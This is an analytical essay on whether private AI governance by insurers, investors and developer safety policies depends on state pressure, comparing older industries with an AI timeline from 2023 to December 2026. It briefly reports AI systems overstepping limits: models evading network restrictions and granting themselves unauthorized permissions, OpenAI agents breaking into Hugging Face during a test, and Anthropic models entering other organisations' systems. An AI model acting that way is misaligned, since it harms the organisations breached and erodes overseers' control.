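Anthropic's listing changed what investors could learn about the company. In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission and the gaps in its insurance. It also disclosed that models had been observed getting around network restrictions and giving themselves unauthorized permissions. Some of this was already public, but a misleading prospectus exposes a company to shareholder lawsuits more reliably than a misleading blog post does. OpenAI's planned US listing would bring it under similar disclosure duties.

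The risks do not seem to have deterred investors, who reportedly ordered about six times as many Anthropic shares as were available. They may have judged the risks small or thought the likely profits justified them. Either way, a company with that many willing buyers can ignore a few who want it to be more careful.

Investors can also push developers to go faster. In mid-2025 OpenAI was valued at about 75 times its previous year's revenue, which made sense only if investors expected enormous growth. Trout argues that start-ups spending capital quickly while promising such growth are under strong pressure to put capabilities ahead of safety. Going public could increase the pressure, since shareholders see results every quarter, while a safeguard against a rare disaster may have no visible benefit for years.

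Some investors also have reason to favor caution. An accident at one developer could damage the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power. A pension fund with shares in every large AI company would lose on all of them, so it has more reason than a founder to want every developer to be careful. The one-day rise in Anthropic's shares after its November delay is weak evidence that investors do not always punish caution. But the pressure for speed looks stronger so far, because investors have put a great deal of money into growth and there is no well-documented case of a major investor withholding money from a frontier developer over safety.

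Insurers are less likely than investors to demand speed, but they may care more about reducing liability than reducing harm. The investor David Sacks, who is on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could help enforce the voluntary White House Accord. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the Accord, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors and officers. That would punish executives who ignored the report, but it could also make them less willing to let staff file reports.

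### How much of this depends on the state

Insurers worry about a developer's conduct mainly because someone might sue. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the draft of California's frontier AI report, argues that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. The history of workplace safety supports this. After US states made employers liable for injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Commission recently moved the other way by withdrawing a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

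Investors depend on the state as well. Company law gives them their votes, and securities law compels much of the disclosure they rely on. Compulsory disclosure can also change what companies do. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, the companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers, according to research cited by Saeri and colleagues.

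Most of the liability and securities law behind this pressure is general and older than modern AI. If a legislature repealed every AI-specific law, victims could still sue developers and Anthropic would still have to report to its shareholders. Insurers also wrote their 2026 exclusions as AI losses mounted, though no law required them to. Pressure from insurers and investors can therefore change while a state axis based on AI rules stays the same. That pressure would weaken sharply if a government shielded developers from lawsuits or promised to pay their damages, so a writer should state what each scenario assumes about liability and securities law.

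### Scoring them apart from developers' own rules

A writer should score insurers, investors, and developers' safety policies separately before combining any of them into a private axis, because they respond to different events. For example, a large court award could make insurers stricter while developers loosen their policies, and an average would hide both changes. The investor score should also be able to go below zero, because investors may push a developer to take more risk.

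Pressure from insurers can overlap with the score for a developer's safety policy. If an insurer made cover conditional on the developer following its own policy, that policy would become more binding. It could even reach the top of the 0 to 4 scale for safety policies if the developer needed the insurer's consent to loosen it. The writer should then count the effect once, in the policy's score, and not again as insurer pressure.

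In late 2026, pressure from insurers on frontier developers looks weak, and pressure from investors probably favours speed. These indicators would show a change:

- the largest amount of cover a frontier developer can buy from an independent insurer, compared with the losses it might cause
- whether two developers of similar size pay different premiums because one is safer
- policies that require tests or safeguards, and claims that insurers refuse because a developer skipped them
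- support for AI safety proposals among shareholders other than the founders
- loans or investments that a developer would lose by breaking a safety promise
- directors whom shareholders elect or remove over safety

Several of these measures are hard to collect because insurance and loan contracts are usually private. Shareholder votes are the easiest to collect, since listed US companies must publish them, but a large vote means little if the board can ignore it. Prospectuses and annual reports are more useful for tracking insurance, because a company may have to disclose gaps in its cover that it would not otherwise mention.

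## Does self-regulation only follow state pressure? Evidence from other industries

A score for safety policies or insurers describes private governance at one moment. It can't show whether the sceptic is right that companies would have set weaker rules if the government had threatened them less. Frontier developers have had safety policies only since 2023, so their record is short. Chemical makers, nuclear operators and fire insurers have regulated themselves for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results.

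### The sceptic's case

The sceptic's main evidence comes from European environmental policy. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, compared voluntary agreements in the plastics and paper industries. They found that the threat of a law makes companies willing to regulate themselves. But after an industry has averted the law, the threat fades and public control over the agreement is weak.

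Forestalling is self-regulation that companies undertake to make a law less likely, and the history of trade associations shows signs of it. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, which traces its origins to 1872, began as a way to protect its members from harmful regulation. Jennifer Nash, in a National Academies book, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. New laws are also most plausible in those industries. Andrew King, a business professor, argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

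However, Nash and King both allow for pressure that does not come from the state. Distrustful citizens can stop buying a company's products, and a campaign group can embarrass it. Héritier and Eckert also could not explain their results by the threat of state action alone. They attribute the difference in performance between the two industries to market incentives.

### What a company weighs

A simple formula shows what the sceptic has to establish. Let *c* be the cost to a company of adopting a rule and *b* the private benefit, meaning anything the company gains from the rule apart from avoiding a law. *R* is what a law would cost the company. The chance of that law is *p0* if the company does not regulate itself and *p1* if it does. The company adopts the rule if

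*b* + (*p0* − *p1*) × *R* > *c*

Suppose the rule costs $10 million and the law would cost $100 million.

| Private benefit ($m) | Chance of a law without the rule | Chance of a law with the rule | Total gain ($m) | Does the company adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3 | No |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 11 | Yes |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | Yes |

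With no private benefit, the company adopts the rule under a serious threat of regulation but not under a slight one. With a benefit of $12 million, it adopts the rule even if there is no threat. Sceptics and their opponents can therefore accept the same formula and disagree only about the size of the private benefit, *b*. Possible sources of *b* include fewer accidents, less waste, customer trust and cheaper insurance.

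A company with a benefit of $8 million is harder to classify. It regulates itself only if there is a threat, but the threat can be so faint that a scenario writer might not notice it. The writer would then see a company regulating itself under a relaxed government and conclude that the state had nothing to do with it.

Even if *b* were always zero, as in the sceptic's world, more state pressure would not always lead to more self-regulation. Companies gain little by trying to stop a law that is almost certain, as in the third row. Self-regulation would therefore be most common when a law was plausible but still avoidable, and would decline as the law became inevitable.

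The formula also explains why control might weaken after an industry averts a law. If the chance of a law falls from 0.40 to 0.05, a company with no private benefit has little reason to keep paying for its rule. It may stop spending money on compliance but formally keep the rule, since abandoning it publicly could revive the threat. A company with a private benefit of $12 million has no reason to change anything.

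The example so far assumes that one company can change the chance of a law by itself, but a legislature usually responds to the whole industry. Suppose 20 similar companies can together lower the chance of a law from 0.40 to 0.20. If each contributes equally, one company's restraint lowers it by 0.01, which is worth $1 million to that company and costs it $10 million, so each would rather let the other 19 pay. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this free riding and two related problems. Bad performers may join a scheme to hide among good ones (adverse selection), and members may sign up but not do the work (moral hazard, in a slightly different sense from the one insurers use). A threat of legislation can therefore lead an industry to found an association without being strong enough to make members follow its rules.

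### A chemical industry code without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a good test of what *b* can achieve, because it had almost no penalties. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one company's carelessness hurt careful companies too.

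Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but set no performance targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association, which had not expelled anyone for poor performance.

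King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made its members cleaner. They used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires factories to file, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount. This let them compare members with non-members that made similar products.

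Companies that joined were already dirtier than others in their line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox instead compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this test depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They are therefore more confident that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed it down. Their models also explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

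Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the industry was improving mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). If so, many companies had a substantial private benefit from polluting less, but the association's code added little to it.

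This weakens the simplest argument for private governance, that companies will police one another to protect a shared reputation. A poor performer could easily sign the code and gain some of the industry's good name, while complying was much harder. Yet the study does not directly support the sceptic's view that self-regulation only follows state pressure, because King and Lenox did not measure how likely a new law was. Members and non-members also worked under the same federal law, so a change in that law cannot easily explain the gap between them. The state's clearest contribution was to require emissions reports, without which neither the public nor King and Lenox could have told a clean plant from a dirty one.

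The programme later became stricter. In 2002 the industry responded to the study by saying it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify. King says a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He has an interest in that account, but if he is right, a study that embarrassed the industry helped tighten a private rule without a new law.

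### What inspectors add

US nuclear operators had a similar problem with shared reputation, but they also had a strong regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the political scientist Joseph Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to King and Lenox, Rees found that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It twice gave its assessment of a member to the Commission, which could then carry out an inspection, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown.

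The institute also benefited from having few members, which made a slack operator easier to spot. Regulation helped too by limiting competition between members, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a careless competitor, a protection that chemical companies lacked.

Before 1979, the Commission could already close unsafe plants, yet the institute did not exist, so the regulator's power alone does not explain its creation. The accident probably prompted it, but operators then had more to fear from both another accident and legislators. One industry and one accident are not enough to show how much each fear contributed. The case is better evidence about what kept the institute effective, since a member that ignored its advice risked a visit from inspectors who could shut down its plants.

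This kind of state pressure differs from the threat of a new law because it relies on powers that a regulator already has. A company that has signed a rule can save the cost of compliance by ignoring it, but it then risks being caught and penalized. As in the pausing game between developers, compliance is the better choice if the penalty and the chance of detection are high enough, even with no prospect of a new law.

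In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on public commitments to police themselves. Plants were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement.

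This evidence partly supports the view that self-regulation only follows state pressure. Close inspection seems to make private commitments more reliable, which fits the nuclear case. But if companies regulated themselves only out of fear, the plants under explicit threat should have been the most diligent, and they were not. Managers may believe more in rules they chose freely. Regulators may also have reserved their threats for the plants that were hardest to reform, in which case the threats themselves did no harm.

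### Fire insurers organised before the law did

American fire insurers built a system of private rules before most lawmakers had decided how to respond to it. Between 1865 and 1920, they formed more than 1,000 agreements, price-setting bodies and data-sharing boards (Schneiberg and Bartley 2001, *Regulating American Industries*). They did this because price wars pushed premiums below the cost of claims, and no insurer had enough data of its own to estimate fire risk. Great city fires, such as Chicago's in 1871, also caused losses that the industry could not pay without raising prices together.

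The private benefit was therefore large, and insurers did not need a threat from the state. Their associations were still fragile, because a large *b* for the industry as a whole does not remove an individual company's temptation to win customers by undercutting the agreed price. One member of the National Board of Fire Underwriters complained that companies voted for rates and then secretly told their agents to ignore them.

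The associations also provoked the laws that followed. Customers objected to cartel prices, and between 1885 and 1910, 24 US states banned insurers from setting prices together. Many later chose to supervise the practice instead, and from 1909, 34 states passed laws that let the associations set prices subject to review by a public commissioner. Sixteen of these laws gave the commissioner power over the general level of prices, while the rest only let the commissioner correct unfair price differences between customers.

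To find out why, Schneiberg and Bartley modelled the chance that each of the 48 US states would pass its first such law in a given year from 1906 to 1930. They found that the theory that industries obtain regulation to enforce cartels they cannot enforce themselves did not fully explain the results. Laws were more likely where farmers and small businesses could challenge big companies politically, where the associations' practices had caused a public crisis, and where courts and professional bodies had endorsed regulation.

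Contrary to the sceptic's account, insurers made private rules first, and opponents of those rules then obtained laws against them. States first tried to break up the insurers' associations and later gave their prices legal backing. A scenario writer who assumed that more state activity always meant stronger private governance would have been wrong about the years when the bans were in force.

The comparison with safety rules is limited because the insurers wanted higher prices, which paid for themselves, whereas a rule against a rare disaster may never earn back its cost. Schneiberg and Bartley also set out to explain the laws, not to measure how well the associations held together before and after them. Their history is therefore stronger evidence about how private rules begin than about whether they can last without the state.

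### A threat that broke an agreement

The insurers show that private rules can start without a threat. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) describes a case in which a credible threat seems to have destroyed a private effort to set a standard. In the 1990s, European freight companies used many incompatible containers, and the standard international container wasted space because it did not suit European pallets. A group of companies that combined road and rail transport began designing a common container through CEN, a European standards body. In May 1997 they reached a preliminary agreement on a design that could hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in the equivalent international container.

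In 2003 the European Commission tried to help by proposing to recognise the design as an official European standard. It also hinted that it might later subsidise the container or make it compulsory. The industry took the hint seriously because the Commission had wide powers over transport and a reputation for imposing laws. On the sceptic's theory, companies should have hurried to finish and adopt the standard.

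Instead, companies that had ignored the design began to oppose it. Barge operators said their boats would carry three of the wider containers side by side instead of four, losing a quarter of their capacity. Deep-sea shippers persuaded the European Parliament to make the container narrower, which would have left it unable to carry pallets as intended. The Council of the European Union, where national governments vote, dropped the proposal after one round of discussion. CEN never held a vote, and the Commission withdrew its plan in 2008.

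Meyer, who interviewed 18 people for the study, concludes that not all companies dislike regulation. The road and rail group may have welcomed a law that forced others to use its design. A company that would gain from a law has a negative *R* and does not want to make the law less likely. Meyer also argues that private rule-making often depends on excluding people who disagree. A barge operator could safely ignore a voluntary standard but not one that might become compulsory, so the threat brought in the companies with the most reason to block an agreement.

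This case supports only limited conclusions. The design had existed for six years without becoming the industry's common container, so it might have failed anyway. The Commission was also promoting one group's design, whereas a government that threatens to legislate unless companies solve a problem leaves them free to choose the solution. Such a threat probably unites an industry more easily, provided the law would hurt every company by a similar amount. If the law would help some companies and hurt others, *R* differs among them in sign as well as size, which makes Meyer's result easier to understand.

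The political scientists Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse argue in *Governance Without a State* (2010) that other pressures can take the place of a capable government where companies face hardly any threat of state intervention. Companies may provide order because they cannot do business without it, or they may respond to foreign governments and international organisations. The sceptic can fairly answer that pressure from a foreign government is still state pressure. But a writer who scores governance country by country would record weak state governance and stronger private governance in the same country.

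### How private rules change the law

Private rules also influence public ones. Companies can forestall a law by regulating themselves only if this makes legislators or voters lose interest in the law. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this with survey experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), and found that voluntary environmental measures by companies reduced support for government rules. Survey opinions don't translate directly into legislative votes, which also depend on lobbying and party loyalty. Still, the result makes it plausible that *p1* is lower than *p0*.

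Private rules can also affect how officials use existing laws. An earlier study by Toffel and Short looked at a self-policing programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. It found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of participating plants, and that those plants had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, as Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports. There was strong evidence of both effects among plants with clean records and none among plants with bad ones. Relaxing scrutiny of the clean plants could make sense because it frees inspectors to visit the others. But if close inspection is part of what makes companies keep their promises, as the 2010 study found, relaxing it too much may make the clean plants less likely to keep theirs.

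When self-regulation averts a law, private rules are strong while public ones are weak. So even if companies regulate themselves only under state pressure, as the sceptic claims, the result is a mixed world, at least for a time. Suppose a legislature threatens to regulate an industry, the companies adopt a strict code, and the legislature drops its bill. State governance, scored by the laws in force, stays low throughout, while private governance rises and may later fall. Counting threats as state governance would narrow the gap, but bills, speeches and private warnings are much harder to score than laws.

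In the insurance case, by contrast, private rules provoked public ones. A writer cannot assume that companies' rules always crowd out laws, or that laws always produce companies' rules. The outcome seems to depend largely on who pays. Voters may be satisfied when they see a company spending its own money to pollute less, but customers who have to pay a cartel's prices have good reason to demand a law.

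### Three claims that sceptics run together

The claim that self-regulation only follows state pressure can mean that the state causes industries to start regulating themselves, that the state keeps their rules effective, or that state regulation and self-regulation always increase and decrease together. Each version needs different evidence, and only the last would make a separate axis redundant.

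Self-regulation often does start under state pressure. Héritier and Eckert found this in both industries they studied, and fear of regulation was at least part of the background to Responsible Care. But fire insurers and the container designers organised for business reasons. Even when state pressure prompts a rule, it does not determine how strong the rule will be later. If two industries adopted codes under the same threat, the one with the larger private benefit could still be following its code ten years later, after the other had stopped.

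The evidence that the state keeps private rules effective is stronger. Responsible Care had no penalties and did not measurably reduce its members' emissions, while the nuclear institute had a regulator behind it and a much better reputation. The plants Short and Toffel studied kept their promises more often when they were closely inspected. King and Lenox, however, propose only that someone informed and independent must be able to punish members, which could be a public regulator, a private certifier, a campaign group or the press. Both the nuclear case and Short and Toffel's Clean Air Act case involve public inspectors, so there is less evidence for private substitutes.

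Even if strong private governance were impossible without a strong state, that would eliminate only one of the four worlds, the one with strong private rules and a weak state. A strong state could still exist with either strong or weak private rules, so three worlds would remain, and a single axis with two poles cannot separate them. The private axis would be redundant only if a strong state also always brought strong private governance. Responsible Care is evidence against this, since it did little to reduce its members' emissions in a country with extensive environmental law and compulsory reporting.

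None of these industries clearly shows private safety rules holding for many years while the state stayed in the background. The insurers' associations lasted closest to that long, but they set prices and their members often cheated. Strong private rules under a weak state are therefore probably harder to sustain than weak private rules under a strong state. Héritier and Eckert found that control weakens after an industry averts a law, but private rules need not collapse at once. In a scenario set four years ahead, even a temporary gap between private and state governance could cover most of the story.

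## Does it only follow state pressure? The AI record from 2023 to December 2026

Researchers who study chemical makers and fire insurers have decades of data. Frontier developers have been regulating themselves for about three and a half years, but nearly every pledge, bill and accident in that time has an exact date, which makes it easier to check which came first.

The seven episodes in the table cover most of the large changes. State pressure here includes threatened laws as well as laws in force, because the sceptic's argument is mainly about threats. Private governance includes both what developers promise and what they do.

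| Episode | State pressure | Private governance | Which moved first? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023: White House commitments and Frontier Model Forum | Up | Up | The state | Companies already did much of what they promised |
| May 2024: Seoul commitments | Up | Up | A company wrote the first policy, then governments spread the idea | Companies copying one another |
| January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Down | Up | The state | Earlier promises falling due, coming EU duties |
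| February 2026: Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Down in Washington, up in California | Promises down | The state | Competition, ambiguous test results |
| July to September 2026: training pauses | Threats up, no new federal law | Up | Neither, since accidents moved both | EU enforcement, a federal investigation |
| 29 September 2026: White House Accord | Bills stalled, but the White House sought promises | Promises up | Both together | Accidents, executives' calls for a slowdown |
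| November to 3 December 2026: midterm elections and Accord deadlines | Up | Promises up | The state, though one costly delay came before the vote | Stock market listings |

### Pledges made while governments prepared rules

The sceptic's account fits 2023 well. That July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. In the same announcement, the Biden administration promised an executive order and said it would pursue legislation (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more companies signed in September, when the administration said it was moving "urgently on regulatory action" (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Four of the original seven founded the Frontier Model Forum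 after the July announcement (Akin Gump, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*).

It is less clear whether the pressure changed what the companies did. According to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, officials drew up the terms in consultation with technology leaders, and the companies may already have been following most of them. The commitments also did not avert a rule. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The companies may still have gained some influence over what the order contained.

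In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, who said the companies had also committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Governments organized the summit, but the idea of a frontier safety policy came from a company, Anthropic, which had published the first one eight months earlier. Anthropic's policy came only two months after the White House commitments, however, so whether companies or governments moved first depends on which event is counted as the start.

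Signing did not guarantee that a company would follow through. Zhipu AI, a Chinese signatory now called Z.ai, still had no published policy when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026. The chemical industry had the same problem with Responsible Care, because signing the code cost companies much less than complying with it.

### What happened when the pressure fell

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each still published a safety policy in February, which suggests that such policies did not depend on pressure from Washington at the time. In May, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections that its policy required.

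This is the clearest mismatch in the table, but it is weaker than it looks. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their policies before the February 2025 Paris summit, so Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were keeping a promise they had made under earlier pressure. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI were also due to begin in August 2025. The ASL-3 protections are better evidence because publishing a policy is only a small burden by comparison.

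In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and gave the political turn towards competitiveness and growth as one of its reasons. This is unusually direct evidence that private governance depends on state pressure, and a sceptic could argue that it follows that pressure after a delay. But thirteen months is a long delay, and if the sceptic can choose its length after seeing the result, almost any record would fit the theory. The direction of state pressure was also unclear. California's SB 53 had taken effect only a month earlier, so pressure was rising in Sacramento while it was low in Washington.

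Anthropic's conduct did not weaken along with its promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise scathing about the company, reports Amodei's October 2026 claim that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. If so, one of Anthropic's largest competitive sacrifices began in the same month that it removed the pledge. Amodei, the company's chief executive, was defending its record when he made the claim.

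### Accidents in a summer without a federal law

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. By the end of September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

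Congress meanwhile passed no AI regulation. On 14 September Trump dismissed the calls for regulation, writing that strict rules would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that Congress could not rush AI legislation. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill by unanimous consent that would require advanced AI systems to have a kill switch. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected that it might also apply to search engines and medical software (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). A single senator can block such a request, so its failure does not show how a majority would have voted. At about the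 end of the month, a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026)).

OpenAI's September pause thus came after the president had rejected new rules. A company gains little by trying to forestall a law it thinks is unlikely, so OpenAI probably had another reason to stop. An obvious one is that a developer whose model breaks into other companies' systems risks lawsuits and lost customers. In the formula from the chemical and nuclear cases, avoiding these losses is part of *b*, the private benefit of restraint.

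Companies may still have felt state pressure even though the president refused to regulate. Two members of the House introduced their own kill switch bill on 23 July, within two weeks of the attack. The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* describes a "sudden groundswell" in favour of federal intervention after OpenAI disclosed what had happened. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others on 4 August to clear up confusion about how it regulated frontier models, and that it kept its rulebook private. A writer who scores state governance from published laws would miss any pressure that rulebook created.

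The accidents probably prompted both companies and politicians to act, rather than either group prompting the other. This distinction matters less to a scenario writer than to a historian, because two axes that always respond to the same accidents will move together even if neither affects the other. Here, though, the two groups did not respond equally. OpenAI stopped some of its training within weeks, whereas Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law by early December.

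### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The Accord therefore covers xAI, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but it does not cover Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer.

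The text sets out four layers of control. It originally had no deadlines, but members of the government's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some, CNA reports.

| Layer | What each company promises | Date agreed on 3 December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum standards must be |
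| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what they test and what they publish |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | First review by 31 January 2027 | What it must do about a serious problem |

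The companies also have until 31 December to draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Some of the wording is loose, since the companies only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. The December statement also refers to monitoring "critical areas", which the parties have not yet fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the news site Semafor.

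Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, according to a legal analysis in the National Law Review. Its deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, since anyone can ask in January which auditor it hired, and a company that has hired none will be embarrassed.

Zuckerberg defended the Accord as a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The National Law Review offers a less self-interested defence, arguing that a duty to have controls and let outsiders test them may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, which new models could soon make obsolete. But this argument supports a legal duty at least as well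 as a voluntary one.

Critics focus on the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm assesses controls it helped design. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and could gain business from the accreditation she recommends. Her complaint still holds, because the National Law Review identifies the same gaps. It adds that the companies need not publish the results.

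Even without penalties, the Accord could raise some scores. xAI would move from 1 to 2 on the safety policy scale if it hired an auditor with access to internal records to check whether the company followed its own policy. An auditor with a narrow brief would not change xAI's score.

### The federal bills beside it

Early on the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even be able to introduce a joint bill before the November elections. The report came too early for the signing to have caused the stall. But the Accord may have made it easier to leave the talks stalled, since opponents of a law could now point to promises from six leading American companies.

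The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the summer of 2026. Like the Accord, it relies on outside audits, but a government official would license the auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work on a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The bill would also require companies to report incidents, and it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under the rule that assigns hybrids by who punishes violations, an audit counts on the private axis under the Accord but would count on the state axis under the FRONTIER Act.

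OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside audits, though it had supported US state laws before.

Other bills are further from agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI. A bipartisan Senate bill focuses on incident reporting, which Warner considers too little because incidents are reported only after something has gone wrong. Congress may therefore fail to pass an AI law even if its members agree that they want one.

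### The midterms and the December deadlines

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. AI was part of the campaign. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines worries about AI safety with anger about the power and water that data centres use, so it is a poor measure of how many people want rules for frontier models.

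The result makes a federal law more likely but far from certain. Trump can veto a bill, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Trahan is still rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits for AI that helps build its own successors, and to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

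One month after the election, the six companies accepted deadlines for promises that previously had none. The first falls just before the new Congress meets in January. A sceptic would expect this from an industry trying to persuade incoming legislators that it is already handling the problem. The White House has a similar motive, because Trump wants AI companies to police themselves and a visible programme helps him argue against a law. But the companies had already promised in September to hire auditors, and that promise would have needed a date eventually, so the election may have affected only the timing.

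The election result cannot have caused Anthropic's six-week training delay, though the company could have expected the Democrats to win. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, four weeks after the election, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes it alongside the Democratic victories and the greater chance of a safety law. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, a week before the vote. The blog adds that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the schedule probably did change, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the dates.

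### Promises follow politics more closely than costly moves do

The evidence that self-governance depends on state pressure consists mostly of company promises. Companies made them at the White House in 2023 while officials prepared an order, at a government summit in 2024, and at the White House again in 2026 while bills were pending. They also made promises with dates attached after an election. Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise when federal policymakers had lost interest in regulation. This pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, since governments organised most of the occasions.

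The costly moves, by contrast, did not follow summits or carry out pledges that governments had just obtained. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections four months after the federal order was revoked. It says it held back Mythos during the first half of 2026, before the Hugging Face attack made AI safety urgent in Congress. OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, and the second came after Trump rejected new rules.

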